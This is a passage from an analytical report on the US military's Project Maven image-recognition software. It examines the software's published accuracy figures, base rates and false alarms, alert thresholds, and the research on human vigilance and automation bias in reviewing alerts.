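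In the 2025 speech, Whitworth said that more data and more types of model would probably strain the agency's computing power again, even with further improvements in latency. In September 2026, according to Harper, Mazol was still calling computing "one of our biggest challenges". He said the Pentagon can't train a model on classified data in commercial data centres. It has asked Congress to fund AI Arsenal, a programme under which the government would own secure data centres and contractors would run them. Mazol also wants computers in containers close to the fighting, and Markham said NGA is setting up regional processing hubs for a similar reason.

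Faster computers barely reduce the total delay when alerts wait a long time for human review. If inference takes 10 minutes and the alert then waits four hours for a reviewer, cutting inference time by 80 percent shortens the total by about 3 percent. More computing power can even lengthen the review queue, because it lets commands run more models on more images.

Bredenkamp (2026), in *Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp*, told a House subcommittee in April that the volume of data NGA takes in will more than triple by fiscal year 2032. Tripling in six years means growth of about 20 percent a year. In the processor example, growth at that rate would offset the entire improvement in about a year.

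The forecast implies that automated tools will have to do a much larger share of the analysts' basic work. If they do 30 percent of it today, and the work triples along with the data while the number of analysts stays the same, their share would have to rise to about 77 percent. The true share could be lower, since a satellite that photographs the same railway yard three times as often produces more detections but few new objects, and good software can merge the repeats into one alert. It could also be higher if new sensors reveal kinds of objects that nobody could see before.

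## How many of the detections are correct?

How much time reviewers spend on false alarms depends on how accurate the models are, and the military has published very little about that. Most of the public percentages come from one journalist, Katrina Manson of Bloomberg. Kraus reports one from Manson's book, Manson gave others in a 2026 interview with The Wire China, and the rest come from a 2024 Bloomberg podcast about her reporting, *Inside Project Maven, the US Military’s Mysterious AI Project*. The oldest figure appears in Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which credits the news site Defense One.

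### What the published percentages measure

| When | Where | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | First combat trials, Middle East | About 80 percent accuracy for people, vehicles and types of building | Trajectory Magazine |
| Early trials | Drone video, Somalia | More than half of detections incorrect | Kraus |
| Not given | The Philippines | 30 percent accuracy or lower | The Wire China |
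| 2022 | Ukraine, before retraining | Detection scores of 10 to 30 percent | The Wire China |
| Reported February 2024 | 18th Airborne Corps | Maven identifies a tank about 60 percent of the time, people about 84 percent | Bloomberg |
| Reported February 2024 | Snow, cloud or a new type of object | As low as 30 percent for Maven | Bloomberg |

The figures of 80 percent accuracy and more than half incorrect could both be right, because the 80 percent may have been recall, while the share of detections that are incorrect depends on precision. The invented desert model in the first section found 80 percent of the trucks, but two in three of its marks were wrong. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson said that the first models in Somalia were "picking up everything". A model that marks nearly everything will have high recall and low precision.

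Manson also recalled that the marks flickered on and off, because the software assessed each frame of video separately. Reported recall therefore depends on whether testers counted frames or objects. If a model recognises a truck in 60 percent of frames, a tester who scores frames will report a recall of 60 percent, while one who scores trucks may report nearly 100 percent, since one mark in ten seconds of video is enough to find the truck. False alarms also add up across frames. At 30 frames a second, a model that wrongly marks one frame in 1,000 will raise a false alarm about every 33 seconds.

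Bloomberg's figures of 60 and 84 percent are the only ones in the table that compare the software with people. The podcast's host applied them to identifying a tank, but *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, applied them to "objects" in general, a much broader claim.

Even "identify a tank" is ambiguous. Testers may have measured recall by showing the model or the analyst images containing tanks and counting how many they found. Or they may have pointed to a vehicle and asked what it was, which tests correct naming. A model could miss half the tanks in a landscape and still correctly name 95 percent of the ones it found. Neither test measures precision, the share of detections that are correct. A model that called every vehicle a tank would identify 100 percent of tanks, but it would also mislabel every other vehicle.

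Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to test its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The 84 percent figure would be a valuable baseline if it came from a careful test. But it's hard to know how far to trust it, because Bloomberg did not report how many images the testers used, how long the analysts had, or whether people and software saw the same pictures.

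Suppose that both figures measure recall and that the analyst's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. An analyst who looks only at what the model marked would find about 50 percent of the tanks (84 percent of 60 percent). An analyst working alone would find 84 percent, but only in the images they look at. A team that could look at 15 percent of its images, the share Robert Work recalled for drone video, would find less than 13 percent of the tanks.

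On these assumptions, screening by the model finds more tanks than people would alone if they could look at fewer than 60 percent of the images. In snow, the model's figure falls to 30 percent, and so does this threshold. Mark Munsell, then NGA's director of data and digital innovation, made a similar argument to Bloomberg, saying the software's biggest advantage was scale because it could run on so many images.

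A test result also depends on the answer key, which people write. According to The Wire China, the Maven team first asked volunteers from the services to label images. The volunteers were inconsistent, and some were so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the imagery. The team then tried several companies, and NGA now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. A model trained on poor labels learns the wrong things, and a good model tested against them can look bad. In Somalia, for example, the algorithm marked a person in the bushes whom no human screener had seen. A tester who used the screeners' notes as the answer key would have recorded that correct detection as a false alarm.

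### Claims of human-level performance

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency makes a stronger claim for its models. In its public description, the agency says Maven has "successfully aided" the combatant commands with several objectives, including improving the models' accuracy "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". This could mean that the models have reached the human level or that they are getting closer to it. The agency gives no figures for any of the three skills.

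NGA's claim and Bloomberg's figures could both be correct. The models may have improved since early 2024, and they may be better at some objects than at tanks. They may also be more accurate than an analyst who has ten seconds per image but less accurate than one who has ten minutes.

Newer sources report progress but give no accuracy figures for detections. CSIS wrote in a 2026 explainer that the performance of MSS had improved dramatically since an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, but this describes the whole platform. Manson told The Wire China that an algorithm had recognised a Chinese destroyer in a recent demonstration for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but that accuracy at sea was still not where anyone would want it to be.

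The most recent public percentage seems to be Bloomberg's, which is more than two and a half years old. The models have probably changed many times since. In 2022, according to Bloomberg, the MSS platform went through more than 50 rounds of improvement in ten months. NGA has begun a pilot programme to accredit models, which could in time produce better figures.

These percentages may also leave out errors in location. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, which draws on Manson's book, reports that images from the targeting software in Ukraine were off by as much as 50 metres. Software can correctly identify a truck but place it on the wrong side of a road. An analyst who only has to confirm the label may never notice the error, but it matters a great deal to someone aiming a GPS-guided rocket.

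### Why accuracy falls in new conditions

Maven's models learned mostly from images of the Middle East, where US drones were flying. Manson told The Wire China that when the military used the models in the Philippines, the objects were different, the background was largely green, and the models could hardly recognise anything. In Ukraine they failed on tanks and on objects in snow.

These failures occur because such models learn from labelled examples rather than from a definition of a tank. During training, software adjusts millions of numbers until the model's output matches the labels on a large set of images, and anything in the images that helps produce the right label can influence the result. If nearly every tank in the examples is a dark shape on pale sand with a sharp shadow, the contrast and the shadow may influence the result as much as the gun barrel does. A snow-covered tank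 under a grey sky lacks both the contrast and the shadow, so the model may miss it. Engineers call this problem distribution shift, which means that the new images differ from the training images in ways that affect the model's output.

Changing the sensor can cause the same problem even if the landscape doesn't change. A truck nine metres long is 30 pixels long in an image where each pixel represents 30 centimetres of ground, but only nine pixels long where each represents a metre, and details such as wheels disappear. Radar works through cloud that blocks an ordinary camera's view. However, a radar image records how strongly surfaces reflect radio waves, so a tank looks nothing like it does in a photograph, and a model generally needs separate training to recognise it. Manson told The Wire China that even a drop of ocean spray could interrupt tracking on a boat with only one camera.

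Early in the war in Ukraine, the models couldn't distinguish intact tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off, so they were no use for assessing damage. A burnt-out tank that still produces a "tank" alert is correctly labelled, but for triage it is a kind of false alarm because the tank no longer matters. Munsell said in C4ISRNET's *Geospatial intelligence agency making strides on Project Maven AI* (2023) that NGA had used scenarios from the war to improve its algorithms.

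Camouflage differs from snow because the people using it can adapt to the model. The Cipher Brief quotes Whitworth as saying his analysts look for things other countries are deliberately hiding. A net that breaks up a launcher's outline causes misses, and a plywood decoy of a launcher causes false alarms. Engineers can add nets and decoys to the training images, but the opponent can then change the nets. An army that learned which features a model relied on could hide only those.

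Retraining helped in Ukraine. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes how the US team gathered more satellite images, including pictures of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, and asked companies to retrain the algorithms overnight. Detection scores then began to recover. David writes in a review of Manson's book that Maven, after later upgrades, helped the Ukrainians identify mobile missile launchers and air-defence radars. A Ukrainian officer called the impact "huge", though this is a judgement of usefulness, not accuracy.

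The Ukrainian example also shows the limit of retraining. The best training images show the enemy's equipment in the landscape and season of the fighting, and many of them become available only after the war has begun. The US military has collected images of Chinese vessels since 2023 to prepare for a war over Taiwan, but it can't easily collect images of those vessels on fire, behind smoke or in wartime camouflage.

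Users may not notice when accuracy falls. A model that fails to recognise tanks in snow may produce fewer detections, without a warning or many uncertain ones. A headquarters that saw its alerts drop after the first snowfall could conclude that the tanks had left.

### Why most alerts about rare objects are false

The desert model raised more false alarms than correct detections when one tile in 50 held a truck. When objects are rarer, the share of correct alerts is much lower, even with a better model. Suppose a large region is divided into one million image tiles, and 100 of them contain one missile launcher each. A better model, with a recall of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, marks 90 of the launchers. It also raises 9,999 false alarms on the 999,900 empty tiles. Of the 10,089 alerts, 90 are correct, a precision of 0.9 percent.

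The same result follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence:

P(launcher given alert) = recall × base rate ÷ [recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

With these numbers, the calculation is:

0.9 × 0.0001 ÷ (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) = 0.0089, or about 0.9 percent

The model produces about 111 false alarms for every correct alert, so better recall would hardly improve precision. Finding all 100 launchers would increase precision only from 0.9 to 1 percent. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 percent would increase it to about 47 percent, because the model would then produce about 100 false alarms alongside its 90 correct alerts.

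The model in this example has a precision of 47 percent, so it is "incorrect more than half the time", yet it wrongly marks only one empty tile in 10,000, which would be an impressive result. Whether the early Maven models in Somalia were bad or had a hard job depends on how often the objects appeared in the video. People and vehicles are much more common than missile launchers, so rarity is a weaker excuse for the poor precision.

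The base rate also explains why a model can do well in a test and badly in use. If half the tiles in the test contained a launcher, the same model, with 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false-alarm rate, would have a precision of 99 percent. Accuracy, meaning the share of all tiles that the model gets right, is even less helpful. The launcher model gets 99 percent of the million tiles right, but a program that never marked anything would find no launchers and still get 99.99 percent right.

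The smaller the objects, the more positions there are to search in each picture, and the more false alarms a given error rate produces. Whitworth told the Council on Foreign Relations that an object fills about 0.00002 percent of the view, but he told The Cipher Brief "about 2/100th of a percent", which is a thousand times larger. He may have misspoken on one of these occasions. A picture has room for 5,000 objects of the larger size or five million of the smaller, so a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per position would give 50 false alarms per picture in the first case and 50,000 in the second.

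Narrowing the search can help as much as a better model. If intelligence reports correctly placed all 100 launchers within 10,000 of the tiles, the original model would raise only 99 false alarms there, and precision would rise to about 48 percent. But if the reports were wrong, the search would miss any launchers outside those tiles.

A second sensor can have a similar effect. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that he always wants several overlapping sources behind a positive identification. If a radar model with the same recall and false-alarm rate examined the same million tiles, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first model, both models would mark 81 launchers and about 100 empty tiles. An alert that required both would be correct about 45 percent of the time, but nine more launchers would be missed. The gain would be smaller if the models shared mistakes, as they might when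 a decoy has both the shape and the metal surface of a launcher.

### Where to set the threshold

In the desert example, raising the threshold cut false alarms but hid more trucks. Cutting false alarms without losing launchers, as in the improvement above from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, requires a better model or more information.

The best threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a detection is correct, C_false the cost of showing a false one, and C_miss the cost of hiding a real one. Showing the detection has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Hiding it has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Showing it is better when hiding it would cost more, which gives this rule:

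show the alert if p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

For example, suppose that a false alert takes up one minute of analyst time, and that a command would spend 199 minutes of analyst time to avoid missing one launcher. The threshold is then 1 ÷ 200, or 0.5 percent, so the software should show a detection with a 0.8 percent chance of being a launcher and hide one with a 0.3 percent chance. The threshold is this low because the command values finding a launcher far more than the minute lost to a false alert.

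The next table uses the same reasoning to compare three possible settings for the search of one million tiles. The middle row is the original model, with its false alarms rounded to 10,000, and the other two rows are invented. The last three columns give the total harm, with one false alarm counting as one unit.

| Threshold | Launchers missed | False alarms | Cost if a miss equals 100 false alarms | Cost if it equals 1,000 | Cost if it equals 10,000 |
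|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 50,000 | 50,200 | 52,000 | 70,000 |
| Middle | 10 | 10,000 | 11,000 | 20,000 | 110,000 |
| High | 40 | 100 | 4,100 | 40,100 | 400,100 |

Each setting is the best choice for one of the three penalties. Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds 30 more launchers, with 330 extra false alarms for each one. Lowering it from middle to low finds only eight more, with 5,000 extra false alarms for each. At 10 seconds per alert, reviewers would need about 17 minutes to reject the false alarms at the high threshold and 139 hours at the low one.

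The rule works only if p is a real probability, so developers first have to calibrate the model's confidence scores against known cases. Even well-calibrated scores can be badly wrong when the base rate changes. Suppose engineers calibrated the launcher model on a test set in which half the tiles contained a launcher. In the region where only one tile in 10,000 contains one, a detection with a score of 0.99 would have about a 1 percent chance of being correct, even if the launchers and the landscape looked exactly as they did in the test set. A threshold of 0.5 percent on the true probability would then correspond to a score of about 0.98.

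The rule also uses the same C_false for every false alarm. One more false alert takes only a few seconds when reviewers have spare time, but when the queue is nearly full it also delays every alert behind it, so C_false rises and the threshold should rise too. A long run of false alarms may also change how carefully reviewers look at the next alert.

### Who decides what a mistake costs?

Choosing a threshold implies a judgement about how bad a missed launcher is compared with a false alarm, even if nobody has discussed it. If a command shows its analysts the original model's 10,089 alerts, of which 90 are correct, it is acting as though a miss were at least 111 times as bad as a false alarm. That may be sensible, but an engineer who chose the threshold because it scored well on a test set may not have meant to make that judgement.

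A review of Manson's book in Inside Story argues that the settings on AI-supported weapons result from choices by both designers and users. Those choices can be informal, as in the early trials in Somalia. Manson told Hendrix that someone who understood drone analysis worked alongside the analysts and helped adjust how they used the algorithms. One choice was whether to mark a person with a box or with a blob, which might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. The analysts were well placed to judge which was better because they had to look at the screen.

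Warning and attack call for different thresholds. In warning, analysts look for departures from normal activity, and a miss could mean a surprise attack. A false alert at first only takes time to check, so a low threshold makes sense. *Raven Sentry*, published by the US Army War College, describes a warning model for Afghanistan that predicted where future attacks would happen. If checking a prediction took an hour and a correct one could save a patrol, the predictions might be useful even if most were wrong.

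When the decision is whether to attack, a false alarm becomes the worse error, because one that survives every check can kill civilians. If a commander considered a wrongful strike 19 times as bad as letting a launcher escape, the rule would require a probability above 95 percent that the target is a launcher. The law of armed conflict also limits such calculations. It forbids attacks directed at civilians, so a commander can't make a doubtful strike lawful by rating the launcher's escape as enormously harmful.

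Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that both warning and positive identification were a "no-fail mission". No threshold on an imperfect model can rule out both misses and false alarms. To avoid every miss, the threshold would have to be zero and people would have to look at everything, which the military bought the software to avoid, while preventing every false alarm would mean showing no detections at all. In practice, a command can use a low threshold for display and require much stronger evidence before a strike, as long as people have time to gather that evidence.

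The harm an error causes also depends on where it happens. Bateman and Manson discussed an argument that US planners could accept more errors at sea than in a city, because a weapon that misses a ship usually hits water. The argument also assumes that commercial ships have had time to leave the war zone, so nearly every remaining vessel is hostile. False alarms would then do less harm and the base rate would be higher, which both favour a lower threshold for attack. But the two assumptions can fail together, because a fishing boat that stayed behind would make the base rate lower than planners thought and put civilians at risk from the threshold they chose.

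For protected sites, however, missed detections are worse than false ones. In a demonstration that Manson described to Bloomberg, MSS drew yellow boxes around points of interest and blue boxes around schools, hospitals and friendly forces. If a model helps to find the hospitals, missing one could contribute to an attack on it, while a false blue box might protect an ammunition store. A command that wants few false yellow boxes before a strike should therefore tolerate many false blue ones, and a single threshold for all classes of object would be wrong for at least one.

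The same problem arises between users, because NGA Maven's detections go to more than 35 other programs, whose users may include a warning analyst, a strike planner and a logistics officer looking for a clear road. If NGA removes low-scoring detections before sending them, the warning analyst can't recover them. If it sends everything with calibrated scores, each command can choose its own threshold, but a tired watch officer may then raise the threshold to clear the screen. Unless the software records that change, people investigating a missed launcher later won't be able to tell whether the model failed to detect it or the officer had hidden it.

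## What do large numbers of alerts do to attention and judgement?

Each reviewer needs a certain amount of evidence before accepting an alert. This personal threshold can change during a shift without anyone noticing, whereas the software's threshold is a setting that somebody can look up after a watch officer raises it.

Psychologists have studied four effects that are relevant to alert triage. People become less watchful over time, miss a larger share of the objects they are looking for when those objects are rare, respond more slowly to a system that often raises false alarms, and accept wrong advice from a system they trust. Some of these effects make people dismiss real alerts and others make them accept false ones, so a headquarters that corrects for the wrong error will make its triage worse.

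### Ability and willingness to say yes

A reviewer might dismiss a real launcher because it looked exactly like a shadow, or because it looked somewhat like a launcher but the reviewer wanted more evidence. Signal detection theory separates these two reasons. It assumes that each alert gives the reviewer a weaker or stronger impression of a launcher. Real launchers give stronger impressions than shadows on average, but some shadows look more like launchers than some real launchers do, so the reviewer has to set a threshold and accept the alerts above it.

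Two numbers describe the reviewer:

- d′ ("d-prime") is the gap between the average impression from real alerts and the average impression from false ones, in standard deviations. It measures the ability to tell them apart.
- c, the criterion, is the position of the reviewer's line. It is 0 when the line is halfway between the two averages, positive when the reviewer is stricter, and negative when the reviewer is more lenient.

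Anyone who knows the right answers can calculate both from H, the share of real alerts that the reviewer accepts, and F, the share of false alerts that the reviewer accepts:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a distance on the bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes 1 and 16 percent becomes −1. A reviewer who accepts 84 percent of real alerts and 16 percent of false ones has a d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion. If the reviewer becomes one unit stricter, those shares fall to 50 percent and 2.3 percent, but d′ is still 2.

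The next table applies this to 1,000 invented alerts, of which 100 are real.

| Reviewer | d′ | c | Real alerts accepted (of 100) | False alerts accepted (of 900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 | 0 | 84 | 143 |
| Stricter | 2 | 1 | 50 | 20 |
| More lenient | 2 | −1 | 98 | 450 |
| Less able | 1 | 0 | 69 | 278 |

An officer who sees only accepted alerts would probably prefer the strict reviewer, because 71 percent of that reviewer's accepted alerts are real, compared with 37 percent for the neutral reviewer. The officer would not see the 50 real alerts that the strict reviewer dismissed. The reviewer in the desert example accepted 14 of 16 real alerts and 5 of 34 false ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.2 and an almost neutral criterion.

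### Watchfulness falls within half an hour

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. They were extensively trained and had good reason to pay attention, but they missed submarines more often the longer they watched. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Academies chapter on tank crews, reports that the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

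Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in steps and report the occasional double step. Their detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first 30 minutes of a two-hour session, and then more slowly. Later studies found that at least half of the total decline usually happens within the first 15 minutes. According to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

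A fast stream of events makes the decline worse, even when the share of real signals stays the same. Irregular timing also lowers performance, because people can't rest between events if they can't predict the next one. A team whose alerts arrive in bursts is exposed to both effects.

Alert triage differs from Mackworth's test because the reviewer has to respond to every alert, rather than only when they notice something. An experiment Raja Parasuraman published in 1979 is closer to triage. His participants heard 15 or 30 sounds a minute for 45 minutes and rated how confident they were that each one was a target. Some listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise. Others listened for a tone slightly louder than usual, so they had to compare each sound with their memory of the normal one.

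Hits and false alarms fell in all four groups, as they would if people had become stricter about what they reported as a signal. The ability to tell signals from non-signals (d′) fell only among people who had to compare sounds with memory at the faster pace. One person meeting the Army's aim of 1,000 decisions an hour alone would make nearly 17 a minute, close to Parasuraman's slower pace. His results suggest that such a reviewer would mainly become stricter.

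Psychologists still disagree about how often ability also falls. A 1995 analysis found that d′ declined in the great majority of 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that many tests produce almost no false alarms. If people become stricter in such a test, hits fall but false alarms can barely fall, so the formula wrongly shows a loss of ability. When they added non-targets that people often mistook for targets, and compared responses to only the targets and these non-targets, the apparent loss disappeared. Other researchers replied that Thomson's team had ignored much of the earlier evidence.

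A person may also stop paying attention for a while. Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion daydreams through 20 percent of the alerts and dismisses all of those. The reviewer then accepts 67 percent of real alerts and 13 percent of false ones, which gives a d′ of 1.6 and a criterion of 0.35. The reviewer appears less able and stricter, although ability and criterion were unchanged for the 80 percent of alerts that got attention. When researchers reanalysed one large data set with a method that allows for lapses, they found evidence of lapses where the earlier analysis had found evidence of declining ability.

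In most laboratory tests, doing nothing counts as answering "no", so lapses in attention lead to missed targets. In military software, lapses may instead let false alerts through if bored reviewers click "accept" out of habit.

### Rare objects are easier to miss

In the launcher example, only 90 of 10,089 alerts were real. Their rarity alone might cause a reviewer to miss many of them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner ran the best-known experiment on this effect in 2005, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises the result. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the searches contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. A shift of about 0.95 in the criterion, which is how much evidence people need before they report a target, could account for the whole change without any loss of ability.

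Some of that shift is reasonable. If p is the share of alerts that are real, and both kinds of mistake matter equally, a reviewer makes the fewest mistakes with this criterion:

c = ln[(1 − p) ÷ p] ÷ d′

With a d′ of 2 and real alerts at 1 percent, the best criterion is 2.3, which leads the reviewer to dismiss about 90 percent of the real alerts. A command that considers missing a launcher far worse than wasting a few minutes would want reviewers to accept alerts much more readily, but telling them so may not be enough. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, but rarity had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted.

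Researchers have replicated the low-prevalence effect many times, with letters, driving hazards, moving displays, baggage images and medical scans. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and US airport screening officers. Military analysts are probably susceptible too, since they also search pictures for things that are usually absent.

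*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40 percent or more of targets when targets appear in no more than 10 percent of searches. It also cites miss rates as high as 30 percent for radiologists and 95 percent for baggage screeners. The last two figures don't show how much rarity contributed, because hard images or poor equipment could also have caused misses.

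Giving up the search too early does not seem to fully explain the rarity effect. This matters for triage because alerts mark where to look, which would make them a good remedy if early quitting were the only cause. People still missed rare targets when Wolfe's team forced them to respond more slowly. The team tried seven changes to the task, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. The bursts also increased false alarms, as one would expect if they had made people more willing to report a target. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* also rejects the early-quitting explanation for moving displays.

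In a newer experiment, reported in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared in 10 or 50 percent of trials. They concluded that mind wandering caused most misses of the rarer targets. If they are right, telling reviewers to accept weaker evidence would do little to help them catch launchers that they looked at without paying attention. But 10 percent is still far higher than the 0.9 percent in the launcher example, and the participants were not professionals.

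### What false alarms do to the people who hear them

The experiment that researchers often cite for the "cry wolf" effect, in which people stop responding to alarms after false ones, found something slightly different. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), a technical report that preceded their 2007 journal article, describes the experiment. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge that was hard to read. They had to press a key when the reading left its safe range.

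Each student completed 80 scored trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge left its safe range in 40 of them. One group had no help. The others heard spoken alerts from an automatic monitor which, depending on the group, was always right, raised 32 false alarms, or missed 32 of the 40 failures. The experimenters told students which kind of mistake to expect.

| Group | d′ for spotting failures | Average response time |
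|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 3.03 | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect alerts | 3.20 | 0.42 seconds |
| Alerts with many false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 seconds |
| Alerts with many misses | 2.61 | 0.88 seconds |

Students whose monitor raised many false alarms did worse than students who had no monitor. They still agreed with 93 percent of the correct alerts, so they hadn't simply stopped listening, but they also agreed with 35 percent of the false ones. The criterion did not differ significantly across the groups. Applying the formulas to the two agreement rates gives a criterion of about −0.5 once an alert had sounded, so these students were lenient if anything.

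The students took 1.69 seconds to respond to a correct alert, four times as long as students with the perfect monitor, probably because the false alarms led them to check the gauge first. Checking is sensible when nearly half of the alerts are false, but it can cause long delays in a busy queue. In the earlier queue example, alerts waited 4.8 minutes on average for a lone reviewer who was busy 80 percent of the time. If distrust made each review 20 percent longer, that reviewer would be busy 96 percent of the time and the average wait would rise to about 35 minutes.

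False alarms also harmed the students' other job, controlling the ball. They did this worse than students with the perfect monitor, even when no alert had sounded. In an earlier simulation of drone flights, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked where people looked (*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*). According to the 2006 report, frequent false alarms drew people's eyes towards the instruments behind the alerts and away from other tasks. An analyst who gets many false alerts might therefore also do worse at reading reports or answering a commander's questions.

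It is less clear why false alarms do more damage than misses. People may notice false alarms more, since a wrong alert is obvious and a miss may not be. *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation whose response bias matches their own* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2018) tested a different explanation in simulated baggage screening. It found no tendency for lenient people to agree more with a lenient aid, or strict people with a strict one.

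The experiment didn't test what happens when false alarms are far more common. In the group with many false alarms, 40 of 72 alerts (56 percent) were correct, compared with 0.9 percent in the launcher example. People who had rejected 100 alerts in a row might well stop checking.

### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to accept a false alert because the software raised it, or to overlook a real object because the software didn't mark it. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, use "automation bias" only for following wrong advice, and "complacency" for failing to notice that advice is missing.

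In their 2010 review of the experiments, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that complacency arises when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. According to a summary of the paper, complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice or training does not eliminate it. Competing tasks are normal in a headquarters where analysts also write reports, answer messages and brief commanders.

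The largest experiment with a military task, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), asked 9,000 adult members of the public in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. Participants gave an answer, usually received advice described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right.

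How often people changed their answers after AI advice depended on how much they knew about AI. The predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. People also changed their answers more often in harder rounds, by about 3 percentage points. Those who had got every practice round right changed their answers 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who had got every one wrong.

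However, changing an answer is not always a mistake, because about half of the advice was right. Most participants could barely do the task. They got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 2.5, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The experiment shows that people with little ability at a task take advice from software, but it doesn't quite show that they trust it too much.

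*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) partly addresses this problem by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and comparing them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Across the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the AI was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent, after adjusting for practice scores, age and other differences.

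This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that military training caused the difference. The cadets were better at the task from the start, getting 77 percent of practice rounds right compared with 52 percent for the public, and no statistical adjustment can remove every difference between the groups. The public also took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT became widely known, while the cadets took it in May 2025.

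Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. This figure is probably misleading as evidence that distrust is a far bigger problem than blind trust, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. About 44 percent of rounds came with AI advice, so the cadets' 1,180 easier rounds should include roughly 520 with advice, close to the 516 in the analysis. If so, a cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after learning that the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice.

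Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when they read that their adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when they read that testing was still under way. The advice was equally likely to be wrong in both cases, so the cadets were responding to a description unrelated to how accurate the advice was. Kahn and colleagues take the difference as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but it is more worrying than they suggest. An official claim that a model performs as well as a human could make reviewers more lenient in the same way, whether or not the claim is true.

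### Which error should a command expect?

The share of alerts that are real probably matters most. If 90 percent are real, the best criterion for a reviewer with a d′ of 2 is −1.1. That reviewer accepts about 94 of every 100 alerts, including more than half of the false ones. The reviewer is making as few mistakes as possible, although this would look like automation bias. The rarity effect now applies to false alarms, because they are the rare item.

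Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that experiments showed more automation bias when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. According to slides on automation hosted by NASA, a higher degree of it brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails. Improving a model therefore doesn't remove the risk that reviewers will rely on it too much, though it does reduce the number of false alerts that reach them.

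The worst case may be a sudden change in reliability. Suppose the lenient reviewer is used to a model whose alerts are 90 percent real, and snow cuts that share to 30 percent. If the reviewer's d′ and criterion stay the same, the share of accepted alerts that are real falls from 94 percent to 44 percent. After a model upgrade, a reviewer used to poor alerts would keep dismissing real objects out of habit. The officer who described clicking "Accept. Accept. Accept." could have been right or badly wrong, depending on how good the alerts were that day.

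Time pressure makes both errors more likely, because a reviewer who spends less time on an alert has less evidence and so a lower d′. It probably also pushes people towards whichever answer takes less effort. A rushed team will accept too many alerts if accepting takes one click and rejecting requires a reason, and will dismiss too many if accepting means writing a report.

Sharing the decision helps only if people judge independently. If two reviewers with a d′ of 2 and neutral criteria each examine every alert, their mistakes are unrelated, and both must accept it, 71 percent of real alerts and 2.5 percent of false ones get through. If the second reviewer just approves whatever the first accepted, the shares stay at a single reviewer's 84 and 16 percent, but each accepted alert is recorded as approved twice. Having two people search together, one of the seven changes that Wolfe's team tried,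 did not improve detection of rare targets.

Experience can improve ability without removing these pressures. An analyst who has studied launchers for ten years will have a higher d′ than a student, and a higher d′ reduces both kinds of error. But the airport officers and radiologists who missed rare targets were also experienced. The results on AI knowledge suggest that a short introductory course could make beginners more trusting, although Horowitz and Kahn surveyed people's existing knowledge and didn't test a course.

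### From students to professional teams

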